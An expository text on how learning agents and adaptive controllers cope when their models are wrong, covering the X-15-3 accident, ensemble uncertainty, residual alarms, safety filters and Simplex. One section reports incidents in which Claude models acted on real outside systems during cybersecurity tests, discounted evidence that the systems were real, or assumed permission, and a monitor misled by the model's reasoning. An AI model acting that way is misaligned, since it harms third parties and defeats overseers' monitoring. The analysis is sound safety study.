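Closing the valve might slow the leak in one plant but have no effect in another. In the second plant, a supply pump is off half the time, the leak slows in 80% of cases when the pump is off and 20% when it is on, and operators happen to close the valve whenever the pump is off. If the recordings leave out the pump, both plants produce identical data. But if the robot closes the valve at a random moment, the leak slows 80% of the time in the first plant and 50% in the second, where leaving the valve alone would give the same result. A model fitted to the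 recordings would predict 80% for both plants, and no number of further recordings would correct it.

This is a failure of identifiability, and it can be solved in the same way as the balancing robot's, by acting in a way that breaks the usual pattern. If the robot closes the valve at random times, the pump can no longer explain the difference. Knowing how the plant is piped would also solve the problem.

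Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent needs a causal model to cope with a wide enough range of changes. If the available recordings are compatible with several causal models, no training method can guarantee such an agent from those recordings alone. Experiments or further assumptions are also needed. This limit matters most for agents like Dreamer 4 that learn from recordings of people's behaviour. An agent that collects its own data is better off, but it still has data only on the actions it has tried, and in an emergency the most informative experiment may be irreversible.

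### When adapting causes the instability

An agent may learn too slowly, but adaptation can also destabilize a system that would have stayed stable with fixed controller settings.

By about 1980, control theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable, provided that the model had the right form and only its parameters were unknown. In the 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues published a counterexample that shook confidence in these controllers. Their system had one slow response, with a time constant of one second, and two much faster ones that the controller's model left out. The system could become unstable even though the omitted responses died away within a fraction of a second.

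The controller multiplies the measured error by a gain, which sets the strength of its correction. Any gain would be safe if the system had only its slow response, but the fast responses make it unstable once the gain exceeds about 17. These responses delay the effect of each correction. When the error oscillates at roughly 2.6 cycles a second, the delay is half a cycle, so each correction pushes the system the wrong way.

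A fixed gain of 5 would work well. But the adaptive controller changes its gain $k$ as it goes. In the simplest case, where it should hold a measurement $y$ at zero, a standard rule is

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = \gamma y^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation. Since $y^2$ is never negative, the gain can only rise. That is fine if $y$ soon settles at zero. A real sensor has some error that never goes away, however, and the gain keeps creeping up. With $\gamma = 1$ and a measurement that swings steadily between −0.5 and 0.5, a gain that starts at zero passes 17 in a little over two minutes. Nothing about the system has changed in that time. The proofs were correct, but one of their assumptions was false, as it is for nearly every physical machine.

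A quiet period can also be dangerous because a robot that is almost still measures mostly noise, which can make its estimates drift. Suppose the robot with $a = 1.10$ and $b = 0.50$ sets its correction strength so that its tilt should shrink to 0.90 of its value at each step, but its estimate of $a$ drifts down to 0.98. It then chooses a correction strength of 0.16 instead of 0.40, and its tilt grows by 2% a step instead of shrinking. A tilt of one-hundredth of a degree takes 233 steps to reach one degree, or about 12 seconds at 20 steps a second. By then the robot is moving enough to provide good data, so it corrects its estimate, the tilt dies away, and the next quiet period begins. Control engineers call these outbreaks bursting. A burst is a nuisance on open floor, but if the leg fails during one, the robot enters the emergency with wrong estimates and a growing tilt.

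Engineers found remedies for both problems. They can stop adaptation when the error is no larger than the noise, make the settings drift back towards a trusted value, or put hard limits on the settings. Each remedy reduces the ability to adapt.

### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968, at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. Its controls had to work in the lower atmosphere and at the edge of space, where the same movement of a control surface has a very different effect. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot could select the control gains. The third, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96.

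The MH-96 adjusted its gain without estimating a model of the aircraft. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) describes how it filtered its own output for oscillations at about half a cycle a second, near the frequency where instability would appear. It lowered the gain when the oscillations exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise, which kept the gain as high as possible throughout the flight. Pilots generally rated X-15-3, which carried the MH-96, at least as highly as the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry.

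The method also kept the aircraft close to instability by design. NASA Flight Research Center's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* mentions problems during development with structural resonance and with actuators that could not move fast enough.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew X-15-3 on its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the flight second by second. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a scientific probe on the wing began to produce electrical arcs, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Two malfunction lights came on. Adams continued his planned manoeuvres, and the nose began to drift to the right. Ground control noticed erratic data but kept telling him that the flight looked good, the last time 36 seconds before he reported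 a spin.

After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel as fast as they could move. Seventeen seconds after that, the aircraft began to break up, and Adams was killed.

In NASA's account, the electrical disturbance initiated the accident and the adaptive controller contributed to it. The disturbance came from a probe whose high-voltage motor arced in thin air. The probe had flown without trouble at lower altitudes, but nobody had tested it for the thinner air of this flight. Barshi and colleagues trace the accident through confusing instruments, poor communication and an overloaded pilot, and conclude that an early decision to abort would very likely have saved the flight. They also conclude that the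 oscillations caused the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that the oscillations would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched the MH-96 off when he changed to manual control, as the procedure required.

Dydek and colleagues focused on the controller. They built a detailed simulation of the X-15 and the MH-96 and represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden loss of 80% of the effectiveness of the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin. The MH-96 entered a limit cycle. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, built on top of a conventional one designed for ten points along the planned flight path. The new controller also used more measurements and allowed for the limits of the control surfaces. With the same fault, the simulated aircraft completed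 its flight almost as well as with no fault. Dydek and colleagues concluded that with modern controllers all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights "would have been performed safely, without incident".

The simulation is good evidence that the modern design copes better with that particular fault. A modern adaptive controller might have saved Adams, but the simulation does not support the claim about the real flight. The fault stood in for an intermittent disturbance that also affected the instruments, but the simulated sensors worked perfectly. A simple automatic controller replaced the pilot, so nobody could misread a display. Dydek and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking before the spin or the recovery from it. The designers also knew they would test a loss of effectiveness, so they gave the new controller an adjustable quantity for the parameter that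 changes.

More simulation of this kind would still leave a gap in certifying adaptive flight controllers. Engineers normally certify a flight controller by its margins, meaning how much the gain or delay could change before the aircraft became unstable. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, points out that the standard tools apply once an adaptive controller has settled, but not while it is still adapting, which is arguably when the margins matter most. His thesis offers numerical methods for that phase, but they require a list of the uncertainties to consider, which is hard to supply for an event nobody expected.

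### A smaller role for adaptation

According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), the loss of X-15-3 was, as of 2014, the only fatal accident of a crewed aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. This is partly because such vehicles rarely flew. When NASA returned to adaptive control for its Space Launch System moon rocket, it gave the adaptive part a much smaller role.

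*Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) lists rockets that an adaptive controller might have saved. In 1998, for example, a modelling error made the first Delta III issue so many roll commands that it ran out of hydraulic fluid. The paper also cites a review of reusable launch vehicles which found that better guidance and control might have mitigated 41% of failures that began in other subsystems.

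A conventional controller with gains scheduled before launch steers the Space Launch System. The adaptive part only multiplies that controller's commands by a number that is normally 1. The multiplier rises when the rocket responds more sluggishly than a reference model predicts, and falls when fast oscillations appear in the commands, an idea the designers took from the X-15. When neither happens, the multiplier returns to 1, which restores the controller's known settings and avoids the endless upward creep of Rohrs's example.

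The multiplier also has hard limits, set in advance as a form of oversight. VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall (2017), in *Evaluating the Stability of NASA's Space Launch System with Adaptive Augmenting Control*, assessed a version limited to between 0.5 and 2. The range is based on an existing requirement that the conventional controller remain stable if its gain halves or doubles. So even if the adaptive part fails and sticks at one of its limits, an otherwise healthy rocket should stay under control.

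That argument is not quite complete, because a gain that keeps changing can destabilise a system that would tolerate any fixed gain in the same range. The 2017 assessment therefore also calculated how much a constantly varying gain could disturb the rocket, and added several other analyses, each with its own limitation. One mathematical proof covered the rising part of the multiplier but not the falling part. Simulations of ordinary variation barely changed the multiplier. The team invented extreme cases to push it harder, but VanZwieten and colleagues note that there could be failures nobody had thought of. NASA also flew the software on an F/A-18 fighter jet, which imitated the sluggish rocket through 95 simulated ascents.

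The rocket first flew on 16 November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. The multiplier stayed within 10% of 1 throughout the ascent except while the boosters were burning out and their thrust was uneven, as the engineers had expected. Artemis I is good evidence that the adaptive part does no harm in a normal flight. Because nothing went badly wrong, the mission did not test whether the adaptive part would rescue a rocket in trouble.

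The limits that make the controller safe also restrict which failures it could correct. If a control surface or engine lost 80% of its effect, the controller would need to multiply its commands by five to restore the original response. With a limit of 2, it would restore only 40% of that response. A robot that has lost a leg needs different movements, which no multiplier can provide.

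## Recognising that the model is wrong

Before an agent can adapt to a fault or call for help, it has to notice that its model no longer fits the world. A wrong prediction does not prove this, since even a good model is sometimes wrong. If the inspection robot's foot slips on the walkway and its model did not predict the slip, there are three possible explanations.

The world may be noisy. Perhaps a foot slips on wet steel one time in ten, and nothing the robot can measure would show which steps will slip. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more data does not remove it. Or the robot may have too little data. If it has crossed wet steel only twice, it has little idea how often it will slip, but it could find out by crossing more often. This is epistemic uncertainty. Finally, the model may lack a relevant variable. If oil sometimes drips onto the walkway and the model has no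 variable for oil, the robot could cross a thousand times and still not learn when it will slip.

A missing variable is hard to notice. If oil came and went during training, the model will treat the slips as noise. Khan and Šiljak (2026) explain in *Nothing to Disagree About* that anything a model cannot identify from its inputs looks like irreducible noise to that model, even if a different model could have learned it. If the walkway was always clean during training, the missing variable leaves no sign, and the model predicts firm footing with high confidence.

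### Disagreement among models

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models, called an ensemble, and see how much their predictions differ. Suppose each of $M$ models predicts an average outcome $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$ due to noise. The total variance is then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the models' predictions. The first term estimates noise, and the second measures disagreement. If five models predict tilts of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees, the second term is 0.004. If they predict 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees, it is 2, which suggests that the data do not settle the answer.

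The agent can calculate how much the models in an ensemble disagree about a plan before trying it, so it could in principle reject a dangerous one. But disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between models. The models usually have the same design and learn from the same or overlapping data, and differ mainly in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. If a robot's leg has snapped and every model was trained on data from an undamaged robot, they will all predict that the leg holds, and their shared error won't show up as disagreement.

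More training can make an ensemble's disagreement a worse measure of its uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that when training drives every member towards the same predictor, disagreement shrinks to zero even if the real uncertainty stays the same. In one example, the evidence makes it equally likely that an event is almost certain or almost impossible. Half the members of a faithful ensemble would predict each, but ordinary training can lead them all to the same answer. *Position* (2025), which argues that methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, shows a related failure. Where an ensemble was systematically wrong about a nearly noiseless process, it overestimated the noise and underestimated its epistemic uncertainty.

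In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a published ensemble of five models trained to predict the movements of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. When the models disagreed more, their errors tended to be larger, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, or two seconds. But the disagreement badly understated the size of the errors. The true value should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction about 68% of the time, but after 100 steps it did so only 4.6% of the time.

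Singh traces part of the problem to the design. The five models share most of one network, so they can disagree only about what that network represents. At every step, the software also feeds the average of their predictions back to all of them, which keeps them from diverging. When Singh let each model continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. A correct ranking may be enough for a planner that only compares ways of walking, but to decide whether walking is safer than lying down, the robot needs to know how large the errors are.

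Singh's data came from ordinary walking, and even the ranking can fail in less familiar situations. For another set of five models, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and later errors when a task policy chose the actions, but almost no correlation (0.03) when the actions were random.

Khan and Šiljak ran the test closest to an emergency, by changing the physics while a simulated robot was pushing a block. Their world model compresses camera images with a pretrained vision network and predicts how the compressed image will change. They trained three copies and compared 200 pairs of runs that were identical except for the change. The table shows how much each quantity was multiplied by the change, for predictions one step ahead:

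| Change | Error in the block's position | Prediction residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Much higher friction | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, at the step it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the models' predictions were much less accurate but disagreed less. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

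Khan and Šiljak found out why by editing the models' inputs. The models used the block's position but not its response to earlier pushes, and only that response could have revealed the change in friction. They conclude that a more varied ensemble would probably not help, because its members would still have no basis for disagreement. The experiment covers one simulated task. The three copies had much less training than the original model, but the original also did not use the block's response.

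### Prediction residuals and the car in socks

A prediction residual is the difference between what the model predicted and what was observed, so it can expose an error that every copy of the model shares. In Khan and Šiljak's test, the residual doubled on the slippery floor. It is difficult to decide how large a residual has to be before it counts as a warning.

A single limit, such as three standard deviations from the mean, catches sudden jumps but can miss a small, lasting increase. Engineers often add up the excess instead:

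$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + r_t - r_0 - k)$$

Here $r_t$ is the latest residual, $r_0$ is its normal value and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when $C_t$ passes a limit. If $r_0$ is 1, $k$ is 0.5 and the limit is 5, a residual of 7 triggers the alarm at once, while a steady residual of 2 takes 11 steps. A steady residual of 1.4 never triggers it. Lowering the allowance or the limit catches more faults but causes more false alarms.

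Domberg and Schildbach found another way that a residual can fail to reveal a change. After their model car had learned to drive on a real track, they pulled socks over its rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car now sometimes slipped and spun out in corners, and its reward fell by around 20%. But the residual, averaged over all measured quantities, barely changed except to become more variable. When they checked the quantities separately, they found a clear peak in the error for angular velocity (how fast the car turns), which they think the averaging had hidden.

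An alarm based on average error can miss a large error in one quantity. Suppose a system tracks 20 quantities, each with a normal error of 1, and the error for one of them rises to 5. The average rises only to 1.2. If the average normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, an alarm set three standard deviations above normal has a limit of 1.3 and does not go off. Checking each quantity separately would catch the change but raise more false alarms. With the same three-standard-deviation limit, a quantity whose error follows a bell curve has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm at any moment. For 20 independent quantities, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5%.

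The system did retrain after the change, and the car learned to drive a little slower to avoid slipping. Domberg and Schildbach do not say what triggered the retraining. Since their system also compares predicted and actual rewards, the drop in reward is the most likely trigger. A drop in reward would come too late for the inspection robot if the first sign of trouble is that it falls from the walkway.

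Residuals also reveal errors only in predictions about actions the agent has already taken. A cracked leg may produce no residual while the robot stands still, because standing puts little load on it. After one limping step, the residual may show that the leg is weak, but the robot has no residual for walking downstairs or lying down. To work out what the error on that step implies for other movements, it needs a model of the fault. In the earlier example of the leaning robot, the first wrong prediction appeared when the robot could no longer prevent its fall.

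### A changed world or a faulty sensor

Even a clear residual does not show what caused it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several possibilities: the dynamics may have changed, an outside force may have acted, the observation may be out of date, or the robot may not have carried out the command. If a delayed sensor reading caused the residual and the robot retrains its model in response, it may damage a model that was correct.

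In two papers led by Geigh Zollicoffer, agents respond very differently to the same signal, surprise. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) treat surprise as evidence that the world has changed. They wanted a detector without a hand-picked threshold, because choosing one requires some idea of what the change will look like. They used DreamerV2, an earlier version of Dreamer, which combines a memory $h$ of the past with a new image $x$ to estimate the current situation $z$.

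Let $q = p(z|h,x)$ be that estimate, and let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. With $h_0$ standing for a blank memory, the detector raises an alarm when

$$D\big(q,\,p(z|h)\big) > D\big(q,\,p(z|h_0)\big) - D\big(q,\,p(z|h_0,x)\big)$$

The left side of the inequality measures surprise, or how far the estimate with the new image is from what memory alone predicted. The right side measures how much the image would help a model with no memory. In a familiar world, memory predicts well, so the left side is small. After a change, memory can become misleading and the inequality may reverse.

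The method's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. An older ensemble method averaged about 28% in simulated robots and 31% in Atari games. When cars in a road-crossing game became invisible, the new detector noticed almost immediately. Its results for changes in the physics of simulated robots were much less even. In the table, the last column gives the chance that a step after the change gets a higher surprise score than a normal step, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

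| Robot and changed setting | Average delay in steps | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, high friction | 6 | at least 0.99 |
| Walker, low friction | 17 | 0.96 |
| Humanoid, high friction | 19 | 0.85 |
| Humanoid, low friction | 60 | 0.75 |
| Quadruped, low damping | 90 | 0.51 |
| Quadruped, high damping | 113 | 0.51 |

Damping is resistance to motion, so of the tests here, the quadruped ones most closely resemble a worn or sticking joint in the inspection robot. Zollicoffer and colleagues tried two other methods, and neither scored above 0.5 on the quadruped tests. All the agents received only camera images, and a detector that also used joint sensor data might do better.

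The detector can also mistake an unfamiliar view for a changed world. In one maze, the researchers disabled the goal, but the detector often reacted to the back of a door, which the agent had rarely seen because it always trained from the other side. The detector identified the real change with 49% accuracy, which rose to 91% after the agent trained from both sides of the door. Wider experience can therefore improve detection, even if it does not include the change itself.

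*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) treats surprise as evidence of faulty sensors rather than a faulty model. When an agent has several sensors, the method searches for the combination that gives the world model the lowest surprise and ignores the rest. With a single camera, it rejects any image that the model reconstructs more than five standard deviations worse than usual. The agent then acts on its model's predictions until an acceptable image arrives.

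The method worked well against the faults it was built for. In simulated driving, the agent kept earning high rewards as up to five of its sensors failed. In a four-lane driving task with one camera, the method scored higher than the alternatives for every type of image corruption tested. It also improved the output of Cosmos, a large video model from NVIDIA, when 75% of the input was corrupted, raising a standard video quality score from 0.755 to 0.810. But the tests corrupted only the observations and left the physics unchanged, and at least one sensor always worked in the tests with several sensors.

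If the physics had changed, the same method could have been dangerous. Suppose the robot's leg snaps and its foot sensor reports no contact with the floor. A model that assumes an intact leg gives this reading a very low probability. If the robot ignores the sensor for that reason, it discards the best evidence of the break and keeps using a model that is now wrong.

Comparing independent sensors can help show whether the model or a sensor is wrong. If a robot's camera, joint sensors and tilt sensor all contradict the model in ways that fit a broken leg, a broken leg is more likely than three separate sensor faults. If only one sensor disagrees, it may well be faulty, but it might also be the only one able to detect the hazard, as a gas sensor would be in a vapour leak.

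### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose an alarm limit or a safety margin with a known error rate. Khan and Šiljak point to work by Cao and Bansal that applies it to a world model's residuals, as an alternative to relying on disagreement.

The method starts with $n$ residuals from a calibration set, which consists of cases that the model did not train on. To allow an error rate of $\alpha$, it sorts them and takes as its limit the one in position

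$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

counting from the smallest and rounding up. With 99 residuals and an error rate of 5%, the limit is the 95th smallest. If the next case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its residual is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it exceeds the limit is therefore at most 5%. The proof doesn't require a bell curve or even an accurate model. A poor model simply produces larger residuals and a higher limit.

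The proof requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case could be swapped without changing the probabilities. New cases therefore have to resemble the calibration cases, and they no longer do once the robot has broken a leg. Suppose the robot stays 5 centimetres from the edge of the walkway because 95% of its past position errors were smaller than that. After the break, its error might exceed 5 centimetres on most steps.

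Conformal prediction is still partly useful as an alarm. It limits the rate of false alarms while conditions stay the same, so a burst of alarms is good evidence that they have changed. But it doesn't guarantee that a change will trigger an alarm. If the agent averages the errors of many measurements before calibrating, as in the test with the socks, the alarm can have exactly the promised false-alarm rate and still fail to detect the loss of grip.

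The guarantee also holds only on average. If a robot spends 90% of its time on open floor, where its margin always suffices, and 10% on walkways, where it suffices half the time, it still meets a 95% standard overall. Because planners favour overrated plans, Wang and colleagues warn that good average calibration does not prove that the selected plans are well calibrated.

Singh tried a related correction, rescaling ANYmal's uncertainty to match the errors in nine recorded episodes and then checking it on a tenth episode. This restored the expected coverage for one standard deviation but not for two, so the uncertainty still did not match the larger errors, which matter most for safety. Singh claims no conformal guarantee for the correction. Some conformal methods adapt to change by widening the margin after each miss. They can reach the right error rate over a long run, but the robot on the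 walkway may not survive the early misses.

### When an agent is wrong about its own situation

An agent built on a language model can be wrong about where it is and what its actions affect. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

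In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept calling their surroundings simulated. It revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which identified biased reasoning (the models read evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing) and recklessness (they were willing to pursue the task even when this could cause harm).

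The models made different mistakes. Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model discounted evidence that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings a simulation, and treated the systems it found as part of the exercise.

To test how Mythos 5 had read the evidence, Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted the output that way for only about 1% of its actions. For a period in which the research model was testing whether the internet was real, the figures were 66% and 31%.

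Claude's case resembles that of a robot with a faulty dynamics model. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that this may bias the models towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are uncertain, though it found no single root cause. The false instructions also supported that assumption. A robot that combines a false factory estimate with new measurements can likewise remain confident in the wrong answer.

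Checks that rely on the agent's own account can share its error, just as models in an ensemble can share each other's errors. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

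The two cases are only partly alike. Khan and Šiljak's predictors did not use the information that would have revealed the slippery floor, whereas copies of Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence when shown it on its own, but the model weighed it wrongly in the middle of a task. A residual might not have helped Mythos 5, since a perfect replica of the internet would return the same outputs as the real one, although actions on the real one can hurt people.

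Correcting the model's beliefs about its situation was also not always enough to stop it. When Anthropic added signs at one point in a replay that the system was real, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model was still about as likely to continue. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live reliably stopped it. By contrast, a robot's planner that learns a leg cannot bear weight will stop choosing plans that rely on that leg, with no change to its goals.

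Opus 4.7's mistake has no close counterpart in a dynamics model, because the next observation may not show whether an agent has permission to act. In replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's system 69% of the time, and 67% when Anthropic added evidence that the company was real. The rate fell to 23% with a notice that access was forbidden, and to zero with a direct message from the operator.

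## What to do when the model cannot be trusted

An agent may know that its model is wrong and still have to act. It can keep planning but assume the worst wherever the model is uncertain, switch to a fallback (a simple response fixed in advance), or ask for help. Designers often combine these options, but a novel emergency can undermine any of them.

### Planning for the worst case

A pessimistic planner uses several models and judges each plan by the model in which it does worst. If $V_m(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ according to model $m$, the agent chooses the policy that achieves

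$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{m}\,V_m(\pi)$$

Suppose the inspection robot has three possible explanations for its trouble on the walkway, each with its own model:

| Plan | Worn motor | Cracked leg | Cracked leg and a solvent leak nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limp to the stairs | 8 | −20 | −20 |
| Lie down | 5 | 5 | −30 |

With only the first two models, the robot lies down, because limping on a cracked leg could end in a fall. If it adds the third, it limps, because lying beside a leak is even worse. The robot ignores the models' probabilities, so one far-fetched model can determine its choice. A hazard missing from every model has no influence.

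Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, review earlier work on this problem. In 2003, Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Other planners considered only models within a fixed error of a reference model. Cohen and Hutter object that such an agent must already know every transition approximately, including those that lead to failure. They argue that it could learn about those only by observing the failures it is supposed to avoid.

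Two methods from 2020 use a simpler calculation. Both train a policy on rollouts from a model fitted to fixed recordings. In MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, the agent subtracts a penalty from every predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's error, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that error is penalized. MOPO uses an ensemble of models and sets $u$ to the largest standard deviation that any member predicts. If the penalty is always at least as large as the harm the error could do, a policy's penalized score in the model cannot exceed its real value. Wang and colleagues list MOPO as a representative defence against errors in predicted dynamics.

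Designers have to choose $\lambda$, the weight on uncertainty when it is subtracted from predicted reward. Suppose limping has a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 2, while lying down has 5 and 0.5. Limping scores higher when $\lambda = 1$ (6 against 4.5), but lying down scores higher when $\lambda = 3$ (3.5 against 2).

MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, treats unknown regions as failures. When the models in its ensemble disagree by more than a threshold, the rollout ends in an imaginary failure state with a large negative reward, so the policy learns to stay where data is plentiful.

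A robot whose leg has just broken may have no such place to go. If the models in its ensemble disagree about everything, every plan ends in the same imaginary failure, so the method cannot distinguish lying down from walking off the edge. The method also applies no penalty when the models agree on a wrong prediction, as they do on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor.

### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the planner unchanged and checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. *AnySafe* (2025) describes the version built on a world model, called a latent safety filter. It combines a value function, which measures how close the robot is to a failure it can no longer avoid, with a policy that steers away from failure. Both use the world model's latent state $z$, a compressed representation of the scene. This lets them handle failures that are hard to write as equations, such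 as knocking over a vase.

Let $l(z)$ be a score that is negative when a failure has occurred. The value function satisfies

$$V(z_t)=\min\{\,l(z_t),\ \max_a V(z_{t+1})\,\}$$

$V$ is the lowest score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If $V$ is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. The filter allows an action if $V$ stays above a threshold, and otherwise substitutes the safest action.

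The filter learns $V$ from the world model's rollouts, so it inherits their errors. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) warns that filters relying on a single predicted future can fail when the dynamics are uncertain. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) built a filter that becomes more pessimistic as prediction errors occur. At each step, it measures the prediction residual for the latent state, sets a radius from recent residuals, and scores the next action by the lowest $V$ within that radius of the predicted state.

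In Cao and Bansal's first test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. An earlier filter, UNISafe, treats states as failures when an ensemble's predictions disagree too much, similar to MOReL. Its disagreement score stayed below the alarm limit until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter detected the error when the car entered the zone and steered it clear of the obstacle.

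UNISafe did better with a simulated robot arm, where the researchers disturbed the timing of the model or its observations. It had the fewest failures, but the arm often stalled because the filter kept classifying the situation as unknown. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the task most often and failed less often than the two remaining filters.

The tests also included 480 trials with recordings from a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the filters received out-of-date observations, the best earlier filter rescued only half as many failing throws as the new one. The arm replayed recorded movements, so this test could not show whether a filter would make the arm stall.

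Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With their simulation settings, if the run resembles the calibration runs, there is at least a 95% chance that the error exceeds the radius on no more than a share $0.3 + 17/T$ of the first $T$ steps. This limit is above 100%, and so uninformative, for the first 24 steps, and it is still 47% after 100. The filter starts with its largest permitted radius to compensate, but they acknowledge that it reacts to errors after they occur and has no formal safety guarantee.

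A filter can also be safe but useless. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, had a planner steer a ball through a maze containing a block. The block appeared only in the camera images. They calibrated three filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions and compared them with a reference filter that had exact information about the block:

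| Filter | Stopped the planner | Reached the goal | Hit a wall or the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| Uses the planner's latent state | 61% | 39% | 4% |
| Uses a latent state also trained on safety labels | 68% | 32% | 1% |
| Has its own encoder, trained only on safety labels | 22% | 72% | 7% |
| Has exact information | 22% | 74% | 3% |

The first two columns cover the 109 episodes in which the ball could reach its goal, and the last covers all 150.

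In a simulated maze, Mootz and colleagues tested a safety filter that used the planner's latent state, which contained almost no trace of a movable block. When they moved the block so that a safe action became dangerous, the filter never changed its decision. To keep the share of dangerous actions it accepted within a 2% limit, it had to refuse 30% of safe actions, compared with 16% for a filter with its own encoder. It still accepted 15% of the actions made dangerous by the block, because the limit applied to all dangerous actions combined. These results come from only one maze, but they suggest that a filter should not depend on the same representation as the planner it checks.

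### The Simplex architecture

A filter needs something safe to switch to. The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, which engineers originally proposed for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). An unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the machine. A monitor watches it and can hand control to a simpler, verified controller, which often just stops the machine. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor also returns control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable.

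This design suits learned agents because engineers do not have to verify the complicated part. They can concentrate on the backup, the monitor and the switch, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced advance verification of the backup with checks while the system runs. With these checks, neural networks provably prevented collisions among simulated F-16 aircraft, even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends Simplex, because design work cannot guarantee that a system will encounter only the behaviour its designers anticipated.

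The basic guarantee is that the system never leaves the recoverable states. A state is recoverable if the backup, starting there, avoids failure for a set number of steps and ends in a region where it can remain safe indefinitely. The monitor allows an action only if the next state is recoverable. Otherwise the backup takes over and follows the safe path that made the current state recoverable. The next state on that path is recoverable too, so the guarantee holds at every step.

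According to Mootz and colleagues, this assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, the backup always responds to the same state in the same way, and the final region is really safe. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the monitor and backup must run correctly in every control cycle. The monitor must also identify recoverable states using the machine's current dynamics.

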